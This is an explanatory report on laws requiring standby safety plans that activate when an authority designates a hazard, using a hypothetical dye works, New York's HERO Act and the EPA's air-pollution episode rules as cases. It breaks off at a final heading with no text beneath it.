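# Safety plans that take effect when a regulator designates a hazard

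## How a designation-triggered rule works and when to choose one

A designation-triggered rule requires a firm to write a safety plan now but to carry it out only after a public authority formally declares that a certain hazard exists. New York enacted one for airborne disease in workplaces, the HERO Act of 2021 (*N.Y. Labor Law Section 218-B*). An older, related example is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix L to Part 51*, a model regulation from 1971 that offers states wording for rules that apply on days of dangerous air pollution. More recently, Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes laws on artificial intelligence that would tighten automatically as the technology advances.

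### The parts, followed through one factory

A hypothetical dye works discharges salty wastewater into a river that supplies drinking water to a town downstream. The river usually dilutes the salts to a harmless level, but in a severe drought, perhaps one summer in six, the flow falls so low that the salts would make the tap water unsafe. The state legislature passes a law to deal with this.

Once the law takes effect, the works has a **standing duty**, meaning something a firm must do at all times. It has to write a drought plan, send a copy to the state water commissioner, train a crew to use the plan, and revise it whenever the production lines change. This costs a modest amount every year, even when there is no drought.

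A **standby plan** is a written safety plan that a firm must have ready but need not yet carry out. The dye works' plan specifies the manager in charge, the two dyeing lines that will stop, the tank that will hold the wastewater and the order in which the valves close. Carrying it out takes two days. Until the plan takes effect, the works may run every line and discharge as usual.

A **designation** is a public authority's formal finding, with legal effects, that a named hazard exists or is serious enough. The official or body with the legal power to make it is the **designating authority**, here the water commissioner. In the fourth summer she looks at the river gauges, the forecast and the readings from the town's waterworks, and signs an order finding a severe low flow. Voicing concern at a press conference would have changed nothing for the works. The signed order is the **trigger**,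 the event that turns the standby plan into an active duty. Because it depends on an official's judgment, it is a **discretionary trigger**. The legislature could also have written a **staged trigger**, with stricter duties at each level, so that one line stops at the first level and both lines at the second.

An **active duty** is something a firm must do only while a designation is in force. During a designation, the dye works must stop the two lines and fill the tank. If it keeps discharging, it commits a separate offence from having no plan. New York's statute likewise sets different penalties for the two failures.

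**Deactivation** is the end of the active duty, by decision, by expiry or by a measured fall in the hazard. The commissioner might withdraw her order when the autumn rain comes. The order might also lapse after thirty days unless she renews it, or lapse when the gauge climbs past a stated mark. The works then returns to its standing duty, ideally with a plan revised to address faults found during the activation, such as a sticking valve.

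**Lead time** is the time from the first usable sign of a hazard to when protective measures take effect. If the commissioner needs five days from the first bad gauge reading to sign an order, and the works then needs its two days to shut the lines, the lead time is seven days. The law can protect the town with two weeks to spare if the river takes three weeks to fall from that first reading to a dangerous level, but it fails if the river takes only four days, even if everyone obeys it.

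### Four other ways to write the law

The legislature had other options for the same river. They differ mainly in who decides that protection starts, and when the bill arrives.

| Form | Who starts the protection | When firms pay | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation-triggered rule | A designating authority, by formal finding | A little at all times, most of it during a designation | The authority waits too long or never acts; plans age |
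| Rule that always applies | The legislature or an agency, once | Every day from the start | Firms pay through the quiet years and lobby for relief |
| Ordinary rule written after the hazard appears | An agency, at the end of a rulemaking | Late, once harm has begun | The rule comes after the damage, or never |
| Emergency order with no prepared plan | An official, during the crisis | All at once | Firms improvise; the official lacks evidence or hesitates |
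| Measured trigger | Nobody on the day; lawmakers chose the number beforehand | Mostly when the number comes up | The number misses the real danger, or reacts to a false one |

A rule that always applies would make the dye works build a treatment plant and run it every year, though it is needed only one summer in six. The advantage is that nobody has to recognise a drought. But running the plant in the other years is wasteful, and the firm has a constant reason to lobby against a rule it is always paying for. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) describes a similar problem in American banking. Congress tightened bank rules in 2010 after the financial crisis, then loosened oversight and capital requirements in 2018 for all but the very largest banks. The 2018 bill followed heavy lobbying by midsized banks and passed both chambers by wide margins. Gould and Van Loo suggest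 that costs that arrive later may rouse less opposition, which would be a reason to prefer a dormant rule to a permanent one.

An agency that waits for a hazard to appear before writing an ordinary rule knows what it is regulating, but the process is very slow. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue each of its standards from 1981 to 2010, averaging more than seven years, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Experts and officials blamed added procedural steps, shifting priorities and strict court review.

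OSHA took the slow route during Covid-19. Its emergency standard for healthcare workers, issued on June 21, 2021, also served as the proposal for a permanent rule. The agency took comments until May 2022 and sent a draft final rule to the White House that December. According to OSHA's *US Department of Labor terminates COVID-19 healthcare rulemaking* (2025), it abandoned the rule on January 15, 2025, to focus on a broader rule for infectious diseases in healthcare, which had been on its agenda since 2009. In September 2025 OSHA dropped the broader rule too. Johnson's *OSHA Announces New Standards Priorities* (2025) describes it as "no longer an agency priority".

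An official may be unable to issue an emergency order quickly, because it means justifying drastic action from scratch in the middle of a crisis. GAO found that OSHA had issued no emergency standard since 1983 because it had struggled to assemble the evidence the statute requires. A later standard, for healthcare in 2021, came fifteen months after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. An order also cannot make a firm do more than it is able to do at the time. If the commissioner orders the dye works at short notice to stop discharging, and the works has no tank or shutdown sequence, it can only close entirely or disobey.

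A **measured trigger** operates when a stated number is reached, with no decision by an official. It can activate the same standby plan as a designation, so the choice between them is whether a number or an official puts the plan into effect. The federal Extended Benefits program, established in 1970, lengthens unemployment benefits in a state when the state's unemployment rate passes set thresholds. It replaced temporary programs that Congress had debated anew in each recession. Under a 1991 statute, a bank that falls short of capital automatically faces heavier oversight and limits on growth, so the agency cannot choose to do nothing, as Gould and Van Loo observe.

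Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, explains what such a trigger gains and loses. It responds quickly and predictably, and litigation is unlikely to delay it. But lawmakers have to do the difficult work of finding a metric and agreeing on the right response in advance, and the formula then uses only the information they built into it. A carbon price set this way, for instance, would not adjust to new research on how strongly the climate responds to emissions. On the invented river, a new mine upstream might add salt and spoil the tap water without the flow gauge ever reaching the trigger level, whereas a commissioner could have taken the mine into account. Many drafters will want to combine a formula with an official's judgment, as the model air pollution regulation does by having the director make the finding, guided by listed concentrations.

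### Why legislate before the hazard comes

Lawmakers do not know when a drought, an epidemic or a bank run will come, and they are poor at acting against such threats in advance. Gould and Van Loo attribute this to incentives, since the costs of prevention fall now on a few firms that can organise against them, while the benefits are scattered, distant and hard to credit to anyone. Congress therefore tends to pass too little legislation against future harms, and passes most of it in the short period after a disaster. Gould and Van Loo conclude that Congress should use that period to pass provisions that will take effect later without another vote.

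Kamin's evidence supports the same conclusion. Congress makes large changes and then does nothing while conditions change. The 1983 Social Security deal was meant to keep the federal pension system solvent for at least seventy-five years. By 2016 the system's trustees expected its trust fund to run out in 2034, and Congress had still not responded.

Legislating early can also make agreement easier. *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* (Fagan 2016) gives the example of a carbon tax that takes effect only if average temperatures rise by a stated amount, say 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels. People who expect that much warming can agree on the tax with people who doubt it, because the doubters believe they will never pay. In a later chapter, Fagan argues that, under fairly general conditions, such rules also reduce the effects of short-term bias and interest-group pressure. This argument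 is theoretical, and it is somewhat weaker when the trigger is a designation, because doubters who would trust temperature measurements may not trust a commissioner's decision. They will want to know who appoints the commissioner before they vote for the bill.

Preparation also takes time. A plant cannot build a wastewater tank in the week of a drought. The model air regulation treats refineries, chemical plants and glassworks, among others, as industries that may need considerable lead time to shut down. A standing duty requires the slow work to be done in advance, so the active duty covers only steps that can be taken quickly during the crisis.

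Firms learn the terms early. Skladany counts this among the main benefits of contingent laws for AI developers, who would know in advance which rules follow from which events. Kamin makes the general point that businesses plan better when they can predict policy. A designation-triggered rule is only partly predictable, because a firm such as the dye works knows exactly what it will have to do but has to guess when.

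Gould and Van Loo acknowledge that a badly designed trigger can lead to too little regulation or too much, but they consider this a weak objection to triggers. They argue that too little regulation is even more likely without a trigger, and that Congress can correct too much because it finds deregulating easy. Other finance scholars think lawmakers overregulate after a crisis and would prefer laws that expire. Gould and Van Loo's argument also depends on the incentives of the US Congress, so a drafter working for a city council or a ministry should check that the same incentives apply there.

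### What goes wrong with dormant rules

Plans become outdated. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* found that the British government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was "outdated and lacked adaptability", and nobody had ever properly tested it. When Covid-19 came, the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. A firm's plan is probably at greater risk of becoming outdated than a government's. The manager named on page one of the dye works' plan may have retired years ago, and no one loses money by failing to notice.

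A more serious worry is that the regulator may never designate the hazard. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and required rapid, stringent regulation of any it listed. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* reports that the agency had listed only a handful sixteen years after enactment. It notes that the Act itself encouraged caution, since it could be read to require protecting health regardless of cost once a pollutant was listed. Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* likewise blames the law for combining a duty to list pollutants, without guidance on how to do so, with short deadlines for very strict rules. Listing under section 112 led to more rulemaking, whereas a designation triggers plans that already exist, but the incentive to delay is similar. Officials are more reluctant to make a finding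 when its consequences are heavier, so a commissioner who can only close the whole dye works will wait longer than one who can close two lines.

This allows a third criticism, that a dormant law lets lawmakers appear to have acted. Critics of the Clean Air Act called some of its mandates "more symbolic than functional", a phrase Giovinazzo takes from John Dwyer's 1990 article *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation*. They objected to lofty goals with no account of how to reach them. A designation-triggered rule invites a similar complaint because legislators get credit when they pass it, but firms don't bear the main cost until an official imposes it, perhaps years later, and takes the blame. One way to judge whether such a law is serious is to look at what it requires before any designation. If nobody inspects the plans and the authority has no budget for monitoring the river, the law is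 mostly for show.

Ronald Reagan made a different objection in 1982, when he vetoed the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act. The bill would have had the government write oil price and allocation controls in advance, for use in a future shortage if Congress approved. In his veto message, which the Reagan Library publishes, he argued that the prospect of controls would discourage companies and households from stockpiling, since the government might nullify their efforts or promise them cheap energy regardless. He also objected to burdensome data collection while the controls were not in use. The Senate sustained the veto, so the bill never became law.

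His first argument applies most strongly to laws that would redistribute what prudent people had saved. A rule that requires every firm to prepare does not punish preparation. Part of the worry remains, because a firm may treat its filed plan as the most anyone could expect of it and wait for the designation even when its own staff can see the river dropping. The point about paperwork applies in full and is a reason to keep plans short.

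### When the form fits

A designation-triggered rule suits a hazard that is intermittent, predictable in type, burdensome to guard against all the time, and recognisable early enough to act on. If any of these conditions is missing, another kind of rule will usually work better.

A permanent rule is better for a constant hazard, such as silica dust in a quarry, and for precautions that cost almost nothing, such as labelling valves. For a designation-triggered rule, lawmakers must be able to say roughly what kind of hazard they fear. Otherwise firms have nothing to write in the plan, and the only option left is a general emergency power, with the weaknesses described above. But lawmakers can require drought plans without knowing which summer will be dry, or how dry. If one reliable number captures the danger, a rule triggered by that measurement will take effect faster than one that waits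 for an official to act.

Recognition is the condition drafters can most easily take for granted, so it is worth checking whether a designation would come early enough. The dye works passes because its lead time is seven days and the river takes three weeks to become dangerous. A chemical store on the same bank would fail if its tank could burst and send its contents to the town's intake in three hours, because no designation could come in time. The store would need a containment wall all year.

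## A complete example: New York's HERO Act

New York's Health and Essential Rights Act, known as the HERO Act, has been through the same cycle as the invented dye works. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on May 5, 2021, more than a year into the Covid-19 pandemic that prompted it, but the legislature wrote it to cover future airborne diseases as well. Private employers wrote standby plans that summer. The state's health commissioner designated Covid-19 in September, and the plans stayed active for 192 days before returning to standby in March 2022. The NY HERO Coalition, an alliance of unions, worker centres and immigrant and legal-aid groups, called the Act the first permanent standard in the country to protect all workers from airborne infection.

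Section 218-b of New York State's Labor Law requires the plans. Another part of the Act lets staff at firms with ten or more employees form joint safety committees with management, whether or not a hazard has been designated.

### Who had to prepare, and what they had to write

Section 218-b applies to almost every private workplace in the state, with no exemption for small firms. It counts part-time staff, independent contractors, domestic workers, farmworkers, delivery workers and people who work through apps as employees. Work sites include delivery vans and most housing that an employer provides, but a home office counts only if the employer can control it. The section does not cover the state, its local governments or public authorities, whose plans come under a separate law.

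Few nail salons or corner shops could write an infection-control plan from scratch, so the legislature instructed the labor commissioner, in consultation with the health department, to publish model standards with minimum requirements on eleven subjects, from health checks and masks to airflow. The bill as first passed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021), called for a model covering all work sites, with a version for each industry. An amendment that Cuomo signed on June 11, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7477* (2021), limited the industry versions to industries that employ a large share of the workforce or have unusual conditions, with a general standard for everyone else.

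The New York State Department of Labor published the result, *The Airborne Infectious Disease Exposure Prevention Standard*, on July 6, according to Mondaq's *New York HERO Act Alert* (2021), a notice on a legal news site. Under the standard, an employer's plan must provide for a health check at the start of each workday, free face coverings, six feet of distance where possible, places to wash hands, and daily cleaning of shared rooms. Many of these controls follow current advice from the state health department or the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so the content of a plan could change during an outbreak without an amendment to the law.

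An employer could adopt the model plan for its industry or write its own, provided that its own was at least as protective. An employer that wrote its own had to reach agreement with the union or, if there was none, give employees "meaningful participation". Adopting the model required no consultation. *New York Extends Designation of COVID-19 as an Airborne Infectious Disease* (2021), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, recommended making few changes to the template outside a section reserved for extra controls, because a heavily edited template might count as the employer's own plan. The Labor Department had earlier posted that such edits probably needed no extra consultation, but it later deleted the statement. The legislature meant the consultation rule to give workers a say, but the rule made the unedited template the safest choice for a cautious employer, even though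 the template was not written for that employer's particular workplace.

Employers had until August 5, thirty days after publication, to adopt a plan and until September 4 to give it to their staff, according to JD Supra's *New York State HERO Act Plans in Effect* (2021). They also had to post it at each work site and include it in the staff handbook if they had one. These were standing duties, and the Act did not yet require any employer to check temperatures or hand out masks.

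### What a designation adds

The health commissioner designates a disease by finding that it is highly contagious and presents a serious risk of harm to public health. After that finding, the standard requires every covered employer to review its plan against current official guidance, update it if necessary, and "promptly" activate it. The employer must then explain the plan to staff orally, give each of them a copy, post it prominently, and keep a copy within reach on every shift.

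In the oral review, employers could explain how the designated disease spreads, what its symptoms are and which jobs at the site carry the most exposure. Their written plans could not be this specific in July because they were, at least nominally, for any airborne disease the commissioner might name. The standard allows employers to hold the review by video, or in a well-ventilated room with masks on.

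While the designation lasts, the employer must keep the controls working, check for new guidance and put one or more supervisors in charge of enforcement. Only supervisors may have that responsibility, so a shop cannot make a cashier responsible for whether customers keep their distance. Proskauer's *Governor Hochul Announces Designation of COVID-19 as an Airborne Infectious Disease* (2021), another law firm's notice, lists these steps in the order an employer had to take them.

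Fisher Phillips pointed out that neither the statute nor the standard defined "promptly" as a number of days, which left employers considerable leeway, and advised them not to use much of it. New York's officials had no figure comparable to the two days that the dye works knew it needed to shut its lines, so they could not know how long after a designation the protection would begin.

### From signature to activation

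The plans took effect 124 days after Cuomo signed the Act. The table sets the main dates against the number of new Covid-19 cases.

| Date | Event | Days since signing | New cases at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5, 2021 | Cuomo signs the Act | 0 | 1,360 a day (adults) |
| June 11 | Cuomo signs the amendment | 37 | 280 a day (adults) |
| July 6 | Labor Department publishes the standard | 62 | 470 a day (adults) |
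| August 5 | Employers must have a plan | 92 | 1,830 on one day in late July |
| September 6 | Commissioner designates Covid-19 | 124 | 4,500 a day |
| November 21 | Plans active | 200 | 6,900 a day |
| March 17, 2022 | Designation ends | 316 | Sharply down from the winter |

The adult figures are daily averages calculated from the weekly counts in *New COVID-19 Cases and Hospitalizations Among Adults, by Vaccination Status* (Rosenberg, Holtgrave and colleagues, 2021), which leaves out partly vaccinated people. The other counts cover all ages and come from two articles in CNYBJ, a central New York business newspaper (*New York State reports 1,830 COVID cases, highest daily total since mid-May* and *New York State reports more than 6,000 COVID cases in Friday update*), and one in Becker's Hospital Review (*COVID-19 cases hit 7-month high in New York*). The two series do not match exactly,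 but they show the same pattern.

The dates only partly support the Act's sponsors, who blamed the health department for the wait. The Labor Department took 62 days to publish the standard, and employers then had 30 days to adopt a plan. For the last 32 days, the plans were already due and only the designation was missing. Section 218-b does not require the health commissioner to wait for the plans, so he could legally have acted sooner, but before August 5 he would have been activating plans that many employers had not yet been required to write. Publishing the standard took half of the total time, and the legislature could have started that work earlier by having a model standard drafted while the bill was pending.

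The case counts also make the commissioner's position in June look reasonable. When Cuomo signed the Act the spring wave was receding, and by the second half of June about 240 adults a day were testing positive and more people were getting vaccinated. The Delta variant, which went from under 2 per cent to over 80 per cent of infections in the region during the study, reversed the trend. Adult cases were three times their June low in the week of July 12 and almost five times a week later, which was a clear warning about seven weeks before the designation. Hospital admissions were a weaker signal at first, rising from 342 new adult patients in the week of July 5 to 600 in the week of July 19.

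Lack of information does not explain the rest of the wait. Rosenberg and most of his co-authors, including the commissioner, Howard Zucker, worked at the state health department. Their paper, published on September 17, eleven days after the designation, recommended masks and distancing alongside vaccination, roughly what the dormant plans contained. The paper does not show when Zucker first saw the figures, but the state was publishing daily case counts throughout.

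On August 23 the bill's sponsors complained that the department had still not declared Covid-19 a serious risk (Gianaris 2021, *Senate Deputy Leader Gianaris, Assembly Member Reyes, Advocates Reveal*). The NY HERO Coalition argued that the Act's wording plainly covered a disease that had killed nearly 200 New Yorkers that month and whose test positivity was at its highest since February. Two dozen business groups, including the state's restaurant and hospitality associations, wrote on August 25 that triggering the Act would be "yet another burden on New York's struggling small businesses". *Calls for NY Hero Act's implementation lack follow up* (2021), in the magazine City & State, reported that the department said it was working on a designation but gave no date.

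Kathy Hochul succeeded Cuomo as governor in late August, and on September 6 she directed the health commissioner to make the designation, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Employers Activate Your HERO Act Plans!* (2021). The statute gives the decision to the commissioner alone. It set no deadline and did not require him to explain himself, so when he waited, the sponsors could only appeal to the governor.

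### Five extensions and an unannounced end

Section 218-b does not limit how long a designation lasts or require anyone to review it. Zucker set the first designation to end on September 30 and committed to reviewing transmission again on that date. In his next order, the New York State Department of Health's *Commissioner's Designation Pursuant to Labor Law § 218-b for COVID-19* (2021), he referred to the CDC's classification of transmission as "substantial" or "high" and extended the designation until October 31. The legislature had left the decision entirely to the commissioner's judgment, and he based it partly on a federal measurement.

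Further extensions ran to mid-December, January 15, February 15 and March 17. Fedorka (2021), in *NY HERO Act COVID-19 Designation Extended A Third Time*, thought the decisions relied largely on the CDC levels, which the Omicron variant was then pushing up. The last extension is harder to explain by case numbers. Seyfarth's *NY HERO Act Update* (2022) noted that cases had been falling quickly for weeks when the acting commissioner, Mary Bassett, renewed the designation in February. She let it end on March 17, after what Hodgson Russ' *New York Employers No Longer Required to Enforce HERO Act Exposure Prevention* (2022) called a "dramatic reduction" in infections. The month's lag was not obviously wrong, because a fall in cases can reverse, as New York had found the previous summer, and a health check at the start of a shift is a small burden.

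On February 10, before the designation ended, the Labor Department also eased the burden on employers by revising its model plan to recommend masks, rather than require them, in most workplaces. Employers still had to screen their staff every day. A designation under section 218-b is either on or off, so officials who wanted something in between had to edit the template. This was quick, but it also let the department remove the plan's best-known protection without anyone finding that the hazard had passed.

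Employers had trouble finding out what was in force. Fisher Phillips complained that the September 30 extension appeared without an announcement on the health department's page or the HERO Act page, although the state had earlier promised to display designations prominently. According to Epstein Becker Green's *New York HERO Act Designation Over Six Months Later* (2022), the state updated the HERO Act page on the afternoon of March 18, the day after the active duty had ceased. Lawyers also differed on how the designation ended. Jackson Lewis' *New York Lifts COVID-19 HERO Act Designation, But Employer Obligations Continue* (2022) reported that the commissioner had rescinded it, while Vary and Dubin (2022), in *New York ends HERO Act designation of COVID-19*, wrote that it had expired. The statute lacks a sentence on deactivation that would have settled the question.

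### Penalties and the right to sue

The labor commissioner can fine an employer at least $50 a day for having no plan, and between $1,000 and $10,000 for failing to follow the plan it adopted. If the employer has violated the section in the previous six years, the daily minimum rises to $200 and the maximum for not following a plan rises to $20,000. The commissioner can also order an employer to stop a violation, and either the commissioner or the attorney general can ask a court to do so.

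The daily fine is a strength of the design because it applies even in years when no hazard is designated and nothing else reminds a firm that it needs a plan. A firm that goes a year without one owes at least $18,250. The larger fine, read literally, applies only to firms that fail to abide by an "adopted" plan, so a firm that never adopted one would avoid it. In an activation lasting thirty days, such a firm would owe a minimum of $1,500, while a firm that wrote a plan and ignored it could owe $10,000. The commissioner may set the daily fine higher than $50, which reduces the problem. A drafter could remove it by making the model plan apply automatically to any firm that has none.

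Workers can also sue their employers under the Act, but the legislature narrowed that right before anyone used it. The Act originally allowed an employee who won to receive up to $20,000 in damages. The June amendment removed the damages, leaving a court order against the employer and payment of the employee's costs and legal fees. It also requires an employee to tell the employer about the violation and wait thirty days before suing, unless the employer has shown in bad faith that it will not fix the problem. If the employer fixes it, the employee cannot sue. The violation must create a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm, and the employee must sue within six months of learning of it. A court that finds the case frivolous can make the employee or the employee's lawyer pay the employer's costs.

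The 30-day wait between giving notice and suing is long for an epidemic that tripled in about four weeks. The first designation, made on September 6, was originally due to end after only 24 days, so an employee who gave notice on the first morning could not normally have sued before then. The wait makes sense for a hazard like a blocked fire exit, which stays blocked until someone clears it, but for a hazard that comes in waves, it leaves enforcement almost entirely to the state.

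An employee whose employer retaliates has wider remedies under the Labor Law's general retaliation provisions. The Act protects people who report violations or who refuse, in good faith, to work in conditions that break the rules and expose them to an unreasonable risk of infection, if the employer knew or should have known of the problem, or heard of it and did not fix it.

### Faults in the drafting

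The most instructive fault is in Section 218-b's definition of "airborne infectious disease", which covers only diseases that spread through the air and that the health commissioner has designated. Before a designation, no disease meets the definition, even one that is filling hospitals. Yet duties that apply before any designation use the same term. Employers must adopt an "airborne infectious disease exposure prevention plan" within thirty days of the standard's publication, whether or not the commissioner has designated a disease.

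Lawyers agreed that employers had to have a plan even when no designation was in effect, since the thirty-day deadline would otherwise have no purpose. They were less sure whether employers also had to post and distribute it then. Jackson Lewis found that the statute and the Labor Department's FAQ required both at all times, while a sentence added to the department's website in March 2022 required them only "when designated". Epstein Becker Green, like Vary and Dubin, gave employers the safe advice that the duties continued.

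The definition may do more damage to workers' right to refuse unsafe work, which concerns exposure to "an airborne infectious disease". If a waiter refused a shift in a crowded, unventilated room in August 2021, when cases were rising but there was no designation, the disease he was avoiding did not yet count under the Act. A court might read the words generously, and other laws might protect him. But read literally, the Act withholds this protection between a hazard's arrival and its designation, the weeks when workers are most likely to notice trouble before officials act on it. Legislators could have corrected this in June, when they reordered the words of the definition, but they kept the designation in it. The repair is to define the disease by how it spreads and to attach the active duties to a separate term, such as "designated disease".

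The state standard leaves another gap by excluding any employee covered by a federal OSHA standard on Covid-19 or airborne disease. OSHA's emergency standard for healthcare workers was two weeks old when New York published its own. The New York State Nurses Association's *NYSNA applauds designation of COVID-19 as an Airborne Infectious Disease* (2021) welcomed the September designation, although under this wording it added nothing for hospital nurses whom the federal standard already covered. The exclusion avoids two sets of instructions for the same ward, but it would also let a weak federal rule displace a stronger state one. When a federal rule ends, workers come back under the state plan without any state official deciding that they should, and perhaps without their employer having a plan ready. By March 2022, Jackson Lewis was telling employers that OSHA had no specific Covid-19 standard.

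The Labor Department's guidance also differed from the Act on safety committees. The department said that employers with at least ten employees had to establish one, but the Act only requires them to let their employees do so, as Fisher Phillips noted.

### What is known about compliance and effect

At a press conference on September 8, Hochul, who had just activated the Act, said of its dormant months that "it never had any teeth" and that many workplaces had not taken it seriously. The remark supported her own decision, and she gave no figures. Roberta Reardon, the labor commissioner, said at the same event that her staff were ready to begin enforcement "now that we have the designation". *Hochul praised as hero of HERO Act implementation* (2021), a report in the local newspaper The Altamont Enterprise, includes both remarks. Reardon's wording suggests that the department had not been pressing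 employers about missing plans since August 5, though the $50 fine was already available.

Enforcement was to depend on employees reporting violations to the Labor Department, as they would any other workplace hazard. That suits a state with far more workplaces than inspectors, but it works poorly where staff fear for their jobs or have never seen the plan. It also misses firms that have no plan in a year with no designated hazard, because nobody is at risk yet and so nobody complains. The law firms that followed the Act most closely reported each new date and duty, but their notices at the end of the designation contain no count of inspections, fines or lawsuits. The share of employers that wrote a plan, and the share that followed it, remain unknown.

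Unions and employers drew opposite conclusions without better evidence. Mario Cilento, president of the state's AFL-CIO union federation, said at the press conference that nineteen million New Yorkers were safer than they had been two days before. Most plans could not have started in two days, let alone prevented infections. Business groups had predicted that the requirements would be too complicated for small firms, but they did not measure the cost.

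Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the HERO Act reduced infections. New cases rose from about 4,500 a day around the time of the designation to 6,900 in late November, with the plans active throughout, but they might have risen further without the plans. There was also no obvious comparison group, because the Act took effect in every private workplace in the state on the same day, and public offices, which it didn't cover, had their own plans.

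The most closely related study is about Oregon, where the state's workplace safety agency issued emergency Covid-19 rules in 2020. In *Emergency temporary standards and COVID-19 trends among Oregon farmworkers*, Cruz-Cano and Payne-Sturges (2025) modelled daily cases and deaths from March 2020 to February 2021 and looked for a change when each rule began. A rule for all workplaces, in force from November 16, 2020, was associated with a statistically significant fall in cases but not in deaths. Earlier rules on farmworkers' housing, transport and work sites showed no significant effect on either.

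These results give the HERO Act modest support. Oregon's general rule, which required distancing, masks, training and a written infection-control plan, resembled New York's active duty. But the model contained no variables except the rules themselves, so the rule's estimated effect would include the effects of anything else that changed in the same weeks. The farmworker findings are weaker still, because Oregon did not record cases by occupation. The researchers assumed that farmworkers caught Covid-19 at the same rate as everyone else in their county, so their estimate could not reflect any protection specific to farmworkers. Oregon's rules also took effect at once, without a dormant phase, so the study cannot show whether a plan written in advance works better than a rule imposed when the hazard arises.

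Section 218-b was still in force in January 2026 and had not been amended since July 2021, so private employers must still keep a plan. NFIB, a small-business association, reminded its members in *New York HERO Act Designation Dropped* that the commissioner can reactivate the Act at any time. A designation is a separate order that does not appear in the statute's text, so an employer has to check the health department's current notices to see whether one is in effect.

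## Writing the plan that firms must hold ready

New York required a plan from almost every private employer, so its officials wrote templates and gave firms good reason to copy them. Air pollution law has required standby plans for longer, but from far fewer firms, mainly steelworks, power stations, refineries and chemical plants. Regulators can therefore read each plan, and around Pittsburgh they have sent several back.

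These rules deal with stagnant air. In a temperature inversion, a layer of warm air traps smoke in the cooler air near the ground. An inversion in 1948 held industrial fumes over Donora, a Pennsylvania mill town, and 20 people died, according to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom. In 1971 guidance quoted by the local campaign group GASP (the Group Against Smog and Pollution), the EPA reasoned that when the air cannot dilute pollution, the only feasible protection is to emit less of it.

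### The federal example of 1971

Federal rules require states to have plans for air pollution emergencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Example Regulations for Prevention of Air Pollution Emergency Episodes* (2013), or Appendix L, contains sample wording that states may adopt but don't have to. It sets three levels: alert, warning and emergency. The state's director of air pollution control declares a level when any one pollutant reaches the listed concentration at any monitoring site and the weather is likely to keep it there, or raise it, for at least twelve hours. For ozone, which rises and falls with sunlight, the director considers whether the high concentration is likely to return within a day.

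| Pollutant and averaging time | Alert | Warning | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide, 24 hours | 0.3 ppm | 0.6 ppm | 0.8 ppm |
| Particles up to 10 micrometres (PM10), 24 hours | 350 µg/m³ | 420 µg/m³ | 500 µg/m³ |
| Carbon monoxide, 8 hours | 15 ppm | 30 ppm | 40 ppm |
| Ozone, 1 hour | 0.2 ppm | 0.4 ppm | 0.5 ppm |
| Nitrogen dioxide, 1 hour | 0.6 ppm | 1.2 ppm | 1.6 ppm |
| Nitrogen dioxide, 24 hours | 0.15 ppm | 0.3 ppm | 0.4 ppm |

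Firms in the listed industries must prepare a standby plan, and the director can demand one in writing from any other polluter. The plan must identify the sources of pollution, state the approximate reduction, and briefly explain how the firm will achieve it at each level. If the director asks for the plan, the firm has thirty days to submit it. The director can then reject it, giving a reason, and order a better one by a set date. If the director doesn't ask, a poor plan will go unnoticed until it is too late to rewrite it, because inspectors have a right to see the plan on site only during an episode.

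The tables of actions in Appendix L set a goal for each industry and leave most of the method to the firm. At the alert level, power stations switch to cleaner fuel and move some generation outside the area, while manufacturers make a "substantial reduction" in emissions by curtailing or postponing production. At the warning level, the requirement depends on how long a manufacturer needs to shut down. Those that need a long time must cut emissions as much as they can, accepting "reasonable economic hardships" if necessary. Those that can shut down quickly must eliminate emissions as far as they can without injuring people or damaging equipment, and at the emergency level all manufacturers must do so.

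An emergency also closes schools, banks, offices and most shops, and bans ordinary driving. Factories must close at once unless the regulation requires them to have an emergency plan. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to welcome the planning duty, since it lets them wind down operations in the order they choose.

The wording has a mistake that a state could easily copy. The warning table has two rows for plants that make steam and none for power stations, although one row tells operators to move electricity generation elsewhere. Read literally, the table lists no action for power stations at that level. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the mistake in July 2026.

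### A steelworks as the air gets worse

Suppose a steelworks normally emits 20 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day. In its plan, it might commit to the following reductions, in tonnes a day. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the federal tables.

| Equipment | Normal | Alert | Warning | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired boilers | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Coke ovens | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Blast furnace and steelmaking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
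| Rolling mill furnaces | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 11 | 5 |

On Monday the National Weather Service forecasts stagnant air. The state's air pollution department begins an internal watch, but the works has no duties yet under the federal text. On Tuesday the 24-hour average reaches 0.3 parts per million and the director declares an alert. The works changes to low-sulfur coal, idles one of its two rolling mill furnaces and postpones burning waste. It blows soot out of the boilers only between noon and 4 p.m., when the air is most turbulent. Emissions fall by a fifth, and the director would have to judge whether that is "substantial", because the text does not define the word.

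On Wednesday the average reaches 0.6, so the warning table applies. The table lists primary metals among both the industries that are slow to cut back and those that can do so quickly, and a steelworks belongs in both groups. Its rolling mill can stop within hours, but its coke ovens can't, because their brickwork cracks if it cools. Instead, the crew leaves the coal in each oven longer and makes less coke. A plan that treated the works as a single unit would either commit the firm to a shutdown that nobody could carry out or let the rolling mill keep running along with the ovens.

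On Thursday the average reaches 0.8, and the works has to stop the blast furnace. If that takes a day, a crew that starts when the director declares the emergency won't finish until Friday. The plan therefore has to include preparations for the shutdown among the steps for the warning level. When the wind returns and the average drops below 0.8, the warning level replaces the emergency, so the works can restart its blast furnace but not its rolling mill.

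A crew could not do all this from the three items Appendix L asks for. It would also need to know how long each step takes, which step comes first and who gives the order.

### The Mon Valley rule

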